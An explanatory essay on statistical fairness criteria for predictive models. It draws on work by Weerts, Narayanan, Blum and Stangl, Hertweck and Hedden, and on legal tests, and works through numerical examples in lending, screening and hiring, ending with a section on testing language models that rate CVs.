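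Checking for unfairness across every combination of characteristics is hard. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) notes that the number of combinations grows exponentially as characteristics are added, which reduces statistical power. Five yes-or-no characteristics give 32 combinations. If an auditor has data on 10,000 people spread evenly across them, and 20% of each group has the outcome, each group contains about 62 people with the outcome. A true positive rate of 80% then has a margin of error of 10 percentage points either way.

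As a compromise, Kearns and colleagues propose that the auditor choose a class of subgroups that simple rules can describe, then search it for the one where the model violates the criterion most. The search amounts to a learning problem, because a rule that picks out a badly treated subgroup also predicts, better than chance, how the model treats people. Kearns and colleagues prove that this problem is computationally hard in the worst case, but standard learning methods often work in practice.

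The auditor must still decide which characteristics to include. Fazelpour and Lipton give the example of an employer whose appraisals depend on height or weight when neither affects the work. Tall and short employees have a real complaint about unequal treatment, but an audit restricted to legally protected groups would not compare them.

### Careful selection in one group, random in another

Statistical parity requires a model to select the same share of each group, but not to select equally well within each. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, 30 in each are well suited, and the employer hires 20 from each. It reads group A's applications closely, and 18 of the 20 people it hires are well suited. It picks from group B at random, and only 6 are. Parity holds, but a well-suited applicant has a 60% chance of being hired in group A and a 20% chance in group B. A year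 later, 14 of the 20 people hired from group B are struggling, compared with 2 from group A. People who already doubted group B could cite these figures as evidence, even though the difference came from how the employer chose.

A model can meet its criterion and still treat people unfairly without anyone intending it. A model trained mostly on group A's data may rank group B's applicants little better than chance, and under a parity constraint it will then fill group B's places from that poor ranking. Requiring equal true positive rates would rule out this outcome, but would still leave open which suitable people are chosen. In *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article about Weerts's report in her university's news outlet, Cursor, Weerts says of a constraint to select equal numbers of men and women that "there are a billion ways to achieve that", and that many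 of them may have nothing to do with why anyone wanted equal numbers.

A model can achieve parity between men and women while disadvantaging some of the women. Fazelpour and Lipton describe an experiment on graduate admissions to a computer science program, in which Lipton and other colleagues trained a model to reach parity without seeing anyone's gender. The model favored applicants who looked likely to be women, so it favored subfields that women already chose more often, such as human-computer interaction, and disadvantaged women applying in male-dominated subfields such as machine learning. Suppose that 80 women apply in human-computer interaction and 20 in machine learning, and that the program admits 30% of men. Without the parity constraint, it admits 16 and 4 of these women, or 20% overall. With the constraint, it admits 28 and 2, which brings the overall rate for women to 30% but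 lowers the rate for women in machine learning from 20% to 10%.

### Parity by making results worse

A cancer screening model finds 90 of 100 cancers in group A and 70 of 100 in group B, and its developers want equal true positive rates. They could lower group B's threshold until the model finds 90 there too, or raise group A's threshold until it finds only 70. The first option adds 60 false alarms and prevents 20 missed cancers, for a net increase of 40 errors. The second adds 20 missed cancers and prevents 10 false alarms, for a net increase of 10. Training that maximizes accuracy under the constraint would therefore produce the second, which misses 20 more cancers in group A and finds no more in group B.

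A model can meet a fairness criterion by performing worse for the better-served group, which Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. In practice, they explain, methods tend to improve results somewhat for the worse-served group and worsen them somewhat for the better-served one. They object only to worsening that benefits no one else. If a hospital can scan a fixed number of people and moves places from group A to group B, it can defend the move because group B benefits from the places group A loses.

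Some egalitarians hold that equality has value in itself, even when it benefits nobody. Mittelstadt and colleagues take this view seriously, but reply that developers rarely do the measurement and analysis needed to defend a model on these grounds. They instead propose minimum rate constraints, which set a floor for every group. With a floor of 85%, the screening model would have to find 15 more cancers in group B, but its results for group A could stay the same. It would then fail a strict parity test by 5 points, although no patient seems to have grounds for complaint.

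### What a discrimination test requires

Weerts traces failures like these to treating fairness as a problem of optimization under a constraint. Her main objection is that a constraint closes the gap between groups in the same way whatever caused it, although different causes need different remedies. False positive rates may differ because the model predicts poorly for one group, in which case the developers need better data. They may also differ because base rates differ, which may reflect either invalid labels or real inequality in society.

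Between July and September 2025, Weerts interviewed 14 data professionals who work with Dutch public and semi-public organizations. All compare selection rates between groups, and error rates where the data allow it. None reported using debiasing methods, and several were reluctant or opposed. They preferred to find and address the cause of a disparity. Weerts sought out people who already work on responsible use of algorithms, so the interviews can't show how common debiasing methods are elsewhere. If professionals avoid a method, that is also weak evidence that it fails.

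The report also compares fairness metrics with the legal test for discrimination. Dutch law prohibits direct distinctions on protected grounds, with a few exceptions. It also prohibits indirect distinctions, where an apparently neutral rule particularly disadvantages a protected group, unless the organization has an objective justification. A group comparison can provide evidence of an indirect distinction, but a court must still settle at least three matters that the comparison does not resolve.

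Judging whether a model treats groups fairly depends on which people are considered comparable. In one of Weerts's invented examples, a model selects 60% of men and 33% of women. Among applicants with long experience, it selects 80% of both, and among those with little experience, 40% of men and 30% of women. Experience explains most of the gap, but whether it excuses the gap depends on whether the job requires that experience. The comparison should also use the relevant population, which for fraud checks in one business sector is the owners in that sector, not the country as a whole.

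To justify a difference between groups, the aim must be legitimate and the means must be suitable, necessary and proportionate. A model that detects honest mistakes is not a suitable means of detecting fraud, however accurately it predicts them. A model is not necessary if a reasonable alternative would disadvantage the affected group less, even if that alternative costs slightly more or works slightly less well. The alternative may not involve an algorithm, so an organization cannot establish necessity by studying only the model it has.

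Being selected for a fraud check counts as a disadvantage even if no penalty follows, and the disadvantage is greater when the check is more intrusive. A gap in selection rates between groups that is proportionate when selection leads to a letter can therefore be disproportionate when it leads to a home visit.

No fixed tolerance determines whether a difference between groups is acceptable. The American four-fifths rule has no standing in the Netherlands, and Weerts adds that even in the United States it does not prove or disprove discrimination by itself. Several interviewees said they should not be the ones to judge proportionality, but had the impression that organizations sometimes leave that judgment to developers. The way a difference is presented can also affect the judgment. Selection rates of 25% and 30% can be described as differing by 5 percentage points or by 20% relative to the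 lower rate.

In its guidance, *Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen*, the institute advises organizations to describe the disadvantage in plain language before they choose a metric. It also states that an organization may not use an algorithm that selects a protected group too often without justification if nobody can find a remedy. A developer working only with constraints would not reach that conclusion, because optimization always returns some model.

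### Fairness as a property of the institution

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that calling an algorithm fair applies a description to the wrong kind of thing, like asking what a number weighs. Narayanan holds that fairness belongs to the whole decision-making system, which includes the institution, its staff, its rules and the people it judges. Statistics about the algorithm alone are weak evidence of how that system treats people.

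He argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, jailing people before trial because of what they might do would still be open to objection. It arguably fails to respect them as responsible agents, and defendants may be unable to understand or challenge the score. Fazelpour and Lipton make a related point with the example of a judge who denies parole to everyone, whatever the facts. Denial rates and error rates are identical in every group and subgroup, but each prisoner with a good case has suffered an injustice, regardless of how anyone else was treated.

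Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let independent auditors test whether the products predict job performance. When journalists tested one tool that scores video interviews, the same video got a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool like this could meet statistical parity and still treat applicants unfairly, because it makes them perform for a machine whose scores mean very little.

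The same algorithm can also have different effects depending on who uses it. Narayanan cites research on Kentucky, where introducing risk scores benefited white defendants more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Within a county, the two groups saw similar increases in release. Suppose a tool recommends release for 50% of each group, and rural judges follow it while urban judges still release 30% of each group. If 80% of white defendants and 20% of Black defendants appear before rural judges, the courts release 46% of white defendants and 34% of Black defendants, even though the tool's recommendations and each judge's decisions satisfy parity.

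Narayanan's objection is stronger than the claim that one metric is not enough. More measurement could address that claim, since checking the labels, adding subgroups and setting minimum rates would each catch one of the failures described above. His objection would remain after all these additions. A model that predicted every defendant's future without error would have equal error rates in every subgroup, but whether the state may jail people for crimes they have not yet committed would still be an open question. The remedies he has in mind lie outside the model, in explanations, appeals, staff with real discretion, or a decision not to predict at all. In the Netherlands, a system accused people of welfare fraud on the basis of flawed data and gave them no opportunity to appeal. The resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021.

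Narayanan's argument shows that no property of a model is sufficient for fair treatment, but not that a model's properties are irrelevant to it. He lists a few cases in which the algorithm was the problem, including a British police tool that flagged too many people from poorer neighborhoods until the police changed it. He also holds that metrics should serve only as diagnostics and never as constraints. This does not follow, because if the model turns out to be at fault, constraining it may be the right fix.

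### When a constraint recovers a better model

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) gives the strongest support for using fairness constraints. It shows that when prejudice has corrupted the training data in certain ways, training with a fairness constraint can produce the same model that uncorrupted data would have produced. The constraint then makes the model more accurate as well as less biased.

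The baseline is the best model that the available information allows. It selects the same share of each group and is wrong about each person with the same probability η (eta), so base rates are equal. Prejudice then affects only group B, which makes up a share r of the population. In one version, each good candidate in group B is falsely labelled negative with probability ν (nu).

In an example with 3,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B, the best model selects half of each group and is wrong about 20% of people (η = 0.2). In group B, it selects 400 good candidates and 100 others, and rejects 100 good candidates and 400 others. Half of the good candidates in group B are then mislabeled as bad (ν = 0.5), so only 200 of the 500 people the model selects are recorded as good, along with 50 of the 500 it rejects. Someone who trusts these records would conclude that it is better to reject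 everyone in group B.

| Model | Errors according to the records | Real errors | Recorded true positive rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model for A, reject all of B | 850 | 1,100 | 80% and 0% |
| Best model for both groups | 950 | 800 | 80% and 80% |
| Reject everyone | 1,750 | 2,000 | 0% and 0% |

Ordinary training selects the model in the first row, which rejects everyone in group B. Requiring equal true positive rates rules that model out, because it would also have to reject everyone in group A, where the labels are accurate and rejecting everyone would add many errors. Training under the constraint therefore selects the best model. Compared with the first model, it makes 100 more errors according to the records but 300 fewer in reality.

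It works because the false labels fall on group B's good candidates at random. The best model finds 80% of them before the mislabeling and 80% of those who remain in the records, so it still meets the criterion. For this kind of bias, recovery requires

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

The first term measures how strongly group A's uncorrupted labels favor the best model, and the second measures how much group B's corrupted labels add or subtract. In the example, the sum is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. If group B made up more than three quarters of the population, the sum would be negative, and rejecting everyone would look best.

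Closely related criteria can fail on the same data. The best model selects 20% of the people labeled unsuitable in group A but 40% of those in group B, because many of those in group B are good candidates with false labels. Also requiring equal false positive rates would exclude this model. The model would satisfy statistical parity here, because it selects half of each group, although Blum and Stangl list parity as inadequate for this kind of bias. Parity does exclude the best model when good candidates from group B are missing from the data. If half of them are missing and the model makes no mistakes, it selects half of group A but only a third of the group B candidates in the data.

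Blum and Stangl call their model stylized, and it assumes unlimited data. Its most important assumption is that mislabeling is random. Suppose instead that the 250 good candidates mislabeled in group B were all people the best model selects. In the records, that model would then appear to find only 150 of the group's 250 good candidates, or 60%, against 80% in group A, and the constraint would exclude it. The hiring example at the start of this section violates the assumption in a similar way. Managers overlooked women who had worked part-time, the model learned the pattern, and equal true positive rates did not help those women.

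An organization that relies on this result therefore needs evidence from outside the labels about how they went wrong. Blum and Stangl reach a similar conclusion and recommend matching the intervention closely to the diagnosis. Their advice is compatible with Weerts's conclusion, which is a criticism of optimizing without analyzing causes.

### What a satisfied criterion is evidence for

Meeting a fairness criterion is evidence against a specific complaint. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) treats the mathematical criteria as measures of particular kinds of unfairness that a reasonable system should not show, and warns that meeting them is not enough to make a system fair. If false positive rates match across two groups and the records are accurate, the model accuses innocent people in both groups at the same rate. Those people can still object if nobody will explain the accusation or hear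 an appeal.

How a model came to meet the criterion also affects what can be inferred from the result. If developers impose no constraint and find equal true positive rates, they have some reason to think that the data are about equally informative for both groups. If they trained the model to equalize those rates, equal rates mainly show that the training worked. Suppose the model's scores for group B are pure noise. With a separate threshold for each group, the model can still identify 80% of the people with the outcome in each group, but in group B it has to flag 80% of everyone to do so.

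Developers who report that a model meets its criterion should therefore also publish each group's rates before and after they imposed the constraint. In the screening example, those rates would show patients that one group's rate fell from 90% to 70% while the other's stayed at 70%, which a reported gap of zero would not show.

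## Matching a criterion to the decision and its harms

Each fairness criterion corresponds to a particular complaint, so an organization can choose among criteria by asking what people could reasonably complain about in its decisions. A loan applicant could complain that the bank refused a loan they would have repaid, or that it approved one that ruined them. A different figure from the confusion matrix measures each complaint.

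### Five questions about the decision

1. What does the decision give or take away? If it gives people something they need, such as a subsidy, those who needed it and went without have the strongest complaint, which favors equal true positive rates. If it imposes a burden, such as an investigation, people who did nothing wrong have the strongest complaint, which favors equal false positive rates. If everyone has the same claim to the thing whatever their circumstances, statistical parity fits best.

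2. Who bears each kind of error? If both kinds do serious harm, the organization should compare both error rates. It must also decide whose position matters most: that of an innocent person (false positive rates), of an official who acts on flags (predictive parity), or of a city that wants to spread needless investigations evenly (false positive shares).

3. Can the organization trust the recorded outcome? If the records understate one group's merit, the best remedy is to correct them. If that is impossible, the organization can turn to statistical parity, which doesn't use outcomes, but it then needs some other evidence that the groups are alike.

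4. Which differences between groups are unjust? An organization that regards a real difference as legitimate can let its decisions reflect it, as predictive parity does. One that regards the difference as the product of injustice has a reason, though not always a sufficient one, to require statistical parity.

5. How large a gap is tolerable? That depends on how much harm each error does and on what it would cost other people to close the gap.

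A judgment about which group differences are unjust can also support a criterion between statistical parity and predictive parity. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, trace the causal paths by which group membership affects an outcome and ask which of them a decision may legitimately reflect. In American law, this question falls under business necessity. The result is statistical parity if no path is legitimate and predictive parity if every path is. Suppose one group's average chance of repaying a loan is 10 percentage points lower than another's, with 6 points due to lower incomes and 4 to insecure jobs. A bank that may consider income but not job security should then make average predictions that differ by 6 points. The method requires a causal model with no hidden common causes. Plečko and Bareinboim leave the list of legitimate paths to law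 and social consensus, but there may be no consensus in a disputed case.

The main moral arguments for and against the criteria are these:

| Criterion | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The groups have an equal claim, or the records hide their equal merit | If needs really differ, some people get what harms them or miss what they need |
| Equal true positive rates | People who qualify should have the same chance whatever their group | It ignores what happens to people who don't qualify |
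| Equal false positive rates | Innocent people should face the same risk of a wrongful burden | The rates can differ merely because one group contains more borderline cases |
| Equal false positive shares | No group should carry more of the needless burden | In a group with few innocent members, each of them faces a higher risk |
| Predictive parity | A flag should be equally good grounds for action in every group | When base rates differ, innocent people in one group may face a much higher risk |
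| Calibration | A score should mean the same for everyone | A lender can ignore evidence of individual merit, score people by neighborhood and still be calibrated |
| Individual fairness | Like cases deserve like treatment | Past injustice may have made people with equal potential look unlike |
| Counterfactual fairness | Nobody should fare worse because of their group | People disagree about what else would differ if someone's group did |

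### One lending decision with changed answers

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, discuss a case from the researcher Reuben Binns, in which a bank's records show that women have repaid loans less often than men. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the bank knows from a trial in which it lent to everyone who would repay. Its model would have decided as follows:

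| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as repaying | 800 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
| Approved, of those who repay | 720 of 800 (90%) | 480 of 600 (80%) |
| Approved, of those who default | 60 of 200 (30%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| Approved overall | 78% | 56% |
| Repaying, of those approved | 92% | 86% |

When a loan is ordinary, records are reliable and default has mild consequences for borrowers, the main harm falls on applicants who would have repaid but were refused. The bank should therefore compare true positive rates. Women are worse off on this measure, at 80% against 90% for men.

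Now suppose that borrowers who default lose their homes. The people with the most serious complaint are then those the bank should never have lent to. The bank approves 30% of the men who will default and 20% of the women who will, so men are worse off. The criterion and the disadvantaged group are both different because the harm is different, even though the figures in the table are the same.

The records may also be misleading. One explanation Binns gives for the gap is that lenders were more lenient with men and let them pay late. If 200 of the men count as repaying only because of this leniency, then 600 people in each group repay by the standard applied to women. The groups would be equally reliable, and the bank would have no good reason to approve 78% of one and 56% of the other. This explanation favors statistical parity.

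Binns's other explanation is that women are more often single parents, which makes repayment harder. In that case the records are accurate, but the difference may still be unjust. Binns suggests that lenders should then consider statistical parity. To approve 78% of women, the bank would have to approve 220 more. Only 120 of the women it now refuses would repay, so at least 100 of the extra borrowers would default. If default is ruinous, parity is a poor remedy for the injustice, and smaller installments might help single parents more.

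Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, recommends this kind of test. Researchers routinely vary their mathematical assumptions to see whether a result still holds, and Cooper wants them to vary their moral assumptions too. Here the choice of criterion depends on whether lenders were lenient with men, which the bank could investigate before choosing. Remedies also involve moral assumptions. Cooper criticizes a proposal to improve predictions for a disadvantaged group by collecting more data only on its members, because it increases surveillance of people who already face more of it.

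### From what is measured to what matters

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, explain why a bank's view of its records matters. They distinguish three spaces. The construct space contains the qualities an organization would like to base its decision on, such as an applicant's perseverance. The observed space contains what it can measure, such as answers to a survey about perseverance. The decision space contains the resulting decisions. They define a mapping from the construct space to the decision space as fair if any two people within a small distance ε of each other in the construct space receive decisions within a small distance ε′ of each other.

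Nobody can observe the construct space, so checking this condition requires an assumption. Friedler and colleagues describe two. Under "what you see is what you get", measured differences between people closely match the true ones. An organization can then achieve fairness, in Friedler and colleagues' sense, by treating people with similar records similarly, and imposing statistical parity may lead to different decisions for people who really are alike. Under "we're all equal", groups have essentially the same true qualities, so large measured differences between them must come from distorted measurement. Treating similar records similarly would then carry the distortion into the decisions, and statistical parity would remove it.

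Hertweck and colleagues object that "we're all equal" conflates the claim that groups have equal potential at birth with the claim that they have equal abilities when they apply. Between birth and application, schools, family income and connections affect how far people develop their potential, and Hertweck and colleagues call the resulting inequality life's bias. In the lending case, leniency toward men is measurement bias, and the difficulties of single parents are life's bias.

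The moral argument for correcting both kinds of bias is based on responsibility. People don't control how others mismeasure them or choose the circumstances they grow up in, so it seems unfair for them to lose a loan or a job because of either. But some of life's bias may be just. Parents who read bedtime stories give their children an advantage, and some philosophers hold that this is never unjust, even if the habit is more common in some cultures than in others. Luck egalitarians would disagree, because they think all inequalities that people are not responsible for are unjust. John Rawls's theory is in between. It permits inequalities that reflect natural talent, provided that social class does not influence them and the institutions that produce them do the most for the worst off.

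Hertweck and colleagues use two counterexamples to reject a plausible rule that combines these points. Under this rule, an organization should require statistical parity if, and only if, the groups have equal potential at birth and either measurement bias or unjust life's bias makes them differ in the data.

In the first example, every fetus has the same underlying risk of a severe and painful disorder, but pollution raises that risk. Because of discrimination, mothers in the green group are poorer and more often live near chemical factories. A prenatal therapy cures the disorder but causes monthly migraines, and a model predicts perfectly who will need it. Suppose the disorder affects 40 of 1,000 pregnancies in the green group and 10 of 1,000 in the orange group. The model recommends therapy for exactly those pregnancies. All the conditions of the rule hold, yet statistical parity would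 require doctors to leave sick children in the green group untreated or to treat healthy children in the orange group and cause them migraines. The model's recommendations are already best for each child, so nobody has a claim to a different decision.

The argument is convincing, and it considers each child separately rather than adding up benefits. But it depends on perfect predictions and enough therapy for everyone. With too few doses or an unreliable test, some children would lose out, and their parents could ask why. The example therefore shows that an unjust difference does not always require parity, but it doesn't show how often real decisions resemble this one.

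The second counterexample concerns drones that rescue people from a flood. More of the orange group live in the dense city and more of the green group in the suburbs, because both groups have a mild, innocent preference for neighbors like themselves. A drone sent to the city is more likely to save someone, so a model that maximizes the number of lives saved might make members of the orange group ten times as likely to survive as members of the green group. Neither mismeasurement nor injustice explains the difference. Hertweck and colleagues still think fairness requires parity, because everyone needs rescue equally, but they would balance it against the number of lives saved. They admit that this example is less robust than the first.

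The argument from equal need supports equal chances of survival. This differs slightly from statistical parity, which equalizes decisions. If a drone sent to a suburban address is half as likely to save the person there as one sent elsewhere, sending drones to the same share of each group leaves suburban residents with half the chance of survival. Applying the argument therefore requires comparing how decisions affect people.

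### Hedden's rooms

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that a perfectly fair predictor can violate most statistical criteria. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024), in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, give a version of his example with numbers. Each person has an objective chance of committing a crime, and an algorithm knows that chance exactly. It flags everyone whose chance is above 0.5. Forty people happen to be in two rooms, and the expected results are these:

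| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of offending | Ten people at 0.9, ten at 0.1 | Ten people at 0.6, ten at 0.4 |
| Offenders | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Flagged | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| True positive rate | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| False positive rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 60% |

An innocent person in room 2 is four times as likely to be flagged as one in room 1. This gap arises because room 2 contains more borderline cases, whereas the gap in the COMPAS dispute arose from different base rates, which the two rooms do not have. Statistical parity holds in this version, but it would fail if five people with a 0.9 chance moved from room 1 to room 2, because the algorithm would then flag a third of room 1 and 60% of room 2. Nobody's score would change, and it is hard to see how moving people between rooms could make the algorithm unfair. Calibration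 holds after every such move, and Hedden concludes that it is the only one of the usual criteria that fairness might require.

Di Bello and colleagues use a case adapted from the philosopher Fabian Beigang to answer the objection that rooms have no social significance, whereas race and sex affect people's lives. Courts in two counties treat youth as evidence of guilt in violent crimes. Muslims are older than Christians on average in one county and younger in the other, so Christians have a higher rate of false convictions in the first county and Muslims do in the second. Anyone who judges fairness by equal error rates would have to call the same system biased against both religions. The system may be unfair to young people, but it does not use religion to judge anyone.

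*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarizes another reply, by Eleonora Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi. Hedden's algorithm uses information about each individual, while most real models make predictions about a person from data about similar people. The four researchers consider this difference morally relevant, so a criterion that Hedden's algorithm can violate without being unfair could still apply to a model that generalizes from groups.

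In room 2, the uncertainty lies in the people themselves. But scores can also cluster near the middle because developers have poor data about a group, and those scores can still be perfectly calibrated. An auditor who sees only scores and outcomes can't tell which of these is the cause. A gap in error rates is therefore a reason to find out whether better information would help the worse-served group, though it doesn't prove unfairness by itself.

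Equal error rates don't prove fairness either. Di Bello and colleagues describe a case in which a jury is biased against Black defendants and prosecutors also bring weak cases against them. Suppose 20 innocent white defendants stand trial and the jury convicts 4. Of 60 innocent Black defendants, 40 face such weak evidence that the jury acquits them all despite its bias. The other 20 face the same evidence as the white defendants, and the jury convicts 12 of them. The false conviction rate is 20% in both groups, but on the same evidence the jury is three times as likely to convict a Black defendant as a white one.

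Di Bello and colleagues propose that nobody should face a higher risk of error because of a protected or socially salient characteristic. Under this principle, the jury is unfair but the algorithm in Hedden's rooms is not. A court that uses low income and childhood exposure to violence as evidence of guilt is also unfair if discrimination makes both more common in minority groups. Di Bello and colleagues develop the principle only for trials. Applying it elsewhere requires a causal model, and they acknowledge that changing a person's race would probably change much else about that person, so the model may be disputed.

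### Comparing benefits and harms

A confusion matrix counts decisions and errors without weighing their effects on people. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, show that statistical criteria have no general connection to welfare. Under certain conditions, however, equal error rates amount to freedom from envy, meaning that no one would rather have another person's treatment. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) proves that, for universities that value both academic preparation and diversity, common fairness criteria almost always lead to an admissions policy that is worse on both than some other policy.

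The alternative is to state what each result is worth to the people affected. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) uses a table of four values, one for each combination of decision and outcome, and compares the average value across groups. Many standard criteria are special cases of this comparison. If every selected person gets a value of 1 and everyone else gets 0, the average over the whole group is the selection rate, which statistical parity equalizes. The average over only the people without the outcome is the false positive rate. Standard criteria therefore already contain assumptions about benefit, such as that a loan is worth as much to someone who will default as to someone who will repay.

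In the lending example, suppose a repaid loan is worth 1 to the borrower, a refusal 0 and a default −2. The average benefit is then (720 − 2 × 60)/1,000 = 0.60 for men and (480 − 2 × 80)/1,000 = 0.32 for women. Under statistical parity, the bank would approve 780 women, of whom at best 600 would repay and 180 default. Women's average benefit would fall to at most 0.24, widening the gap with men. Parity adds at most 120 repaid loans and at least 100 defaults, so it can benefit women on average only if the harm of a default to the borrower is less than 1.2 times the benefit of a repaid loan.

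Stating the values still leaves open how to distribute them. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) separates the interests of the decision maker, the people judged and a social planner who evaluates the distribution. If U_s is the average benefit in group s, an egalitarian planner tries to minimize the sum of the differences |U_s − U_t| between groups. A planner who follows Rawls tries to maximize the smallest U_s. The method then calculates the best available trade-offs between the planner's aim and the decision maker's, and the parties choose among them.

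On a data set of German loan applicants, the lender's utility depended heavily on the theory of justice applied. With separate rules for each group, the lender could keep about 98% of its maximum utility under the Rawlsian aim. Eliminating the difference between groups, as the egalitarian aim demands, left it with less than 75%. Randomizing decisions near the threshold improved the egalitarian trade-off.

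Showing these costs in advance helps the parties negotiate, but it also lets a lender choose whichever theory of justice costs it least. Gupta and colleagues chose their values to represent possible preferences, not to recommend them, and a bank that sets the cost of default without asking borrowers can justify almost any policy. Averages also hide harm to individuals, because one borrower's gain can offset another's ruin.

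Equalizing average benefit can produce bizarre decisions. Wilms and Heitz simulate a choice that resembles giving patients a life-saving treatment with severe side effects. Treatment is worth 1 to a patient who has the disease and −1 to one who does not, so it benefits a patient on average only if the probability of disease is above 50%. As the simulation moves toward equality, it reaches a point where patients in one group are treated only if their probability of disease is above 42%, while everyone in the other group is treated. Beyond that point, the best rule withholds treatment from the patients in the second group who are most likely to be sick and treats the rest. This is the levelling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues criticize in ordinary parity constraints. The Rawlsian aim does not justify it, because harming the better-off group does nothing for the worst-off one.

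A model can apply different rules to different groups even when group membership is left out of the data. Wilms and Heitz found that an existing method that is never given the protected characteristic had approximated a different threshold for each group, presumably through correlated features. An organization that objects to group-specific thresholds therefore has to examine the decisions as well as the inputs.

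### What a fairness tree settles

Developers who want quicker guidance can use a decision tree. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) recommends one from Aequitas, a bias audit toolkit made at the University of Chicago. The first question is whether the user cares about representation or errors. Representation leads to statistical parity or to equal numbers from each group. If the user cares about errors, the next questions are whether they trust the labels and then whether the intervention is punitive or assistive. For a punitive intervention, the user chooses whose risk to compare. Choosing everyone leads to equal false positive shares, choosing people who receive the intervention leads to equal false discovery rates, and choosing people who don't deserve it leads to equal false positive rates.

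The tree helps translate a concern into a metric. It prevents a developer from checking a fraud model's false negatives when the main worry is false accusations, and policy staff can follow it without knowing the formulas. The handbook also notes which data some metrics require. An organization that investigates only flagged people can calculate the false positive share and the false discovery rate, but not the false positive rate, which requires outcomes for people who weren't flagged.

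The tree starts with the hardest moral choice, between representation and errors, so users have to make it without the tree's help. The argument over Hertweck and colleagues' rule is about this choice. The handbook does suggest statistical parity for supporting disadvantaged groups or countering historical bias in the data. But a user who starts with errors and then reports untrustworthy labels ends at counterfactual fairness instead of statistical parity, even though the handbook lists immunity to measurement error among parity's advantages. The handbook also says that users can generally trust the labels in most data sets, which the health-cost and hiring examples in the previous section give good reason to doubt.

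The tree's branch for assistive interventions separates two criteria that are equivalent. It leads to equal true positive rates if the organization can help only a small fraction of people in need, and can lead to equal false negative rates if the organization can help most of them. The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, so if one is equal across groups, the other must be too.

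Several decisions also don't fit the punitive and assistive categories. A loan helps borrowers who repay it and may harm those who default, and a welfare investigation can burden one household and uncover underpayments to another. Users should also check the handbook's formulas, because it labels the selection rate as positive predictive value and gives the formula for positive predictive value as the one for equalized odds. A developer who copied the formula given for equalized odds would test the wrong criterion.

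Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness Through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, object to treating the law as such a tree because European courts decide cases in context and no single metric or threshold ensures compliance. They recommend asking why a particular distribution of benefits and burdens is right before asking what should be equal. A tree can still serve as a checklist if the organization records its reason for each answer.

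### Where a tolerance comes from

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and other American agencies included the four-fifths rule in their 1978 guidelines on employee selection as a rule of thumb for spotting hiring practices that might be discriminatory. No theory of fairness implies 80% rather than 75% or 90%. According to Hertweck and colleagues, vendors of hiring software nevertheless treat the rule as a hard constraint, and the online demonstration of AIF360, a toolkit for bias audits, counts statistical parity as satisfied whenever a model passes it. The City of Amsterdam instead advises its developers to set a threshold for each use.

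A ratio also depends on which result the organization counts. If a bank approves 90% of one group and 75% of another, the ratio is 0.83 and the bank passes the four-fifths rule. But it refuses 10% of the first group and 25% of the second, so members of the second group are two and a half times as likely to be refused. For the same reason, a model can pass a ratio test on true positive rates and fail it on false negative rates, even though requiring exact equality of either rate is the same criterion. True positive rates of 90% and 80% pass the four-fifths rule, but the false negative rates are then 10% and 20%, which differ by a factor of two.

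A better tolerance is based on the gap's consequences. In the lending example, a 10-point gap in true positive rates means that the bank refuses 60 reliable women whom it would have approved at the men's rate. The bank might tolerate a few points if these women can get the same loan from another lender at a slightly higher price, but it should tolerate much less if refusal means losing a home. The people affected may set a stricter limit than the developers would. The bank also has to weigh these harms against the harm of closing the gap, including any additional defaults.

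Sample size limits how small a gap can be confirmed. With 800 men and 600 women who repay, the gap between the groups has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so even an observed gap of zero could not confirm that the true gap is below 3 points.

### When a language model assesses people

An employer can give a general-purpose language model a job description and a set of CVs and ask it to score or rank the applicants. The same five questions apply, but the employer has to answer them because the model's developer does not know what decision will follow or whom each error will harm. If the developer tested the model's fairness on one task, the result is only weak evidence about its fairness on another.

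A conventional hiring model is trained to predict a recorded outcome, such as a performance review. A language model may rate an applicant 8 out of 10 without anyone having specified what the 8 predicts. Calibration has no meaning until the employer names an outcome, and comparing error rates requires the employer to collect data on that outcome. Until then, the employer can measure only selection rates and how ratings respond to changes in the CV. These are easier to measure, but they may not address the most serious complaint.

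The simplest test changes an applicant's name and pronouns and leaves the rest of the CV alone. If the rating changes systematically, the applicants have a strong complaint, whatever the error rates. A model that passes may still mark down career breaks or membership of a women's sports team. Whether it should ignore career breaks depends on whether they affect the work and why women take more of them, so the employer still has to decide which group differences are unjust.

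Ratings may also vary with the wording of the instructions, the order of the CVs or chance. The employer therefore has to test the whole setup over repeated runs, using the instructions it will use in practice, and test it again after the developer updates the model.

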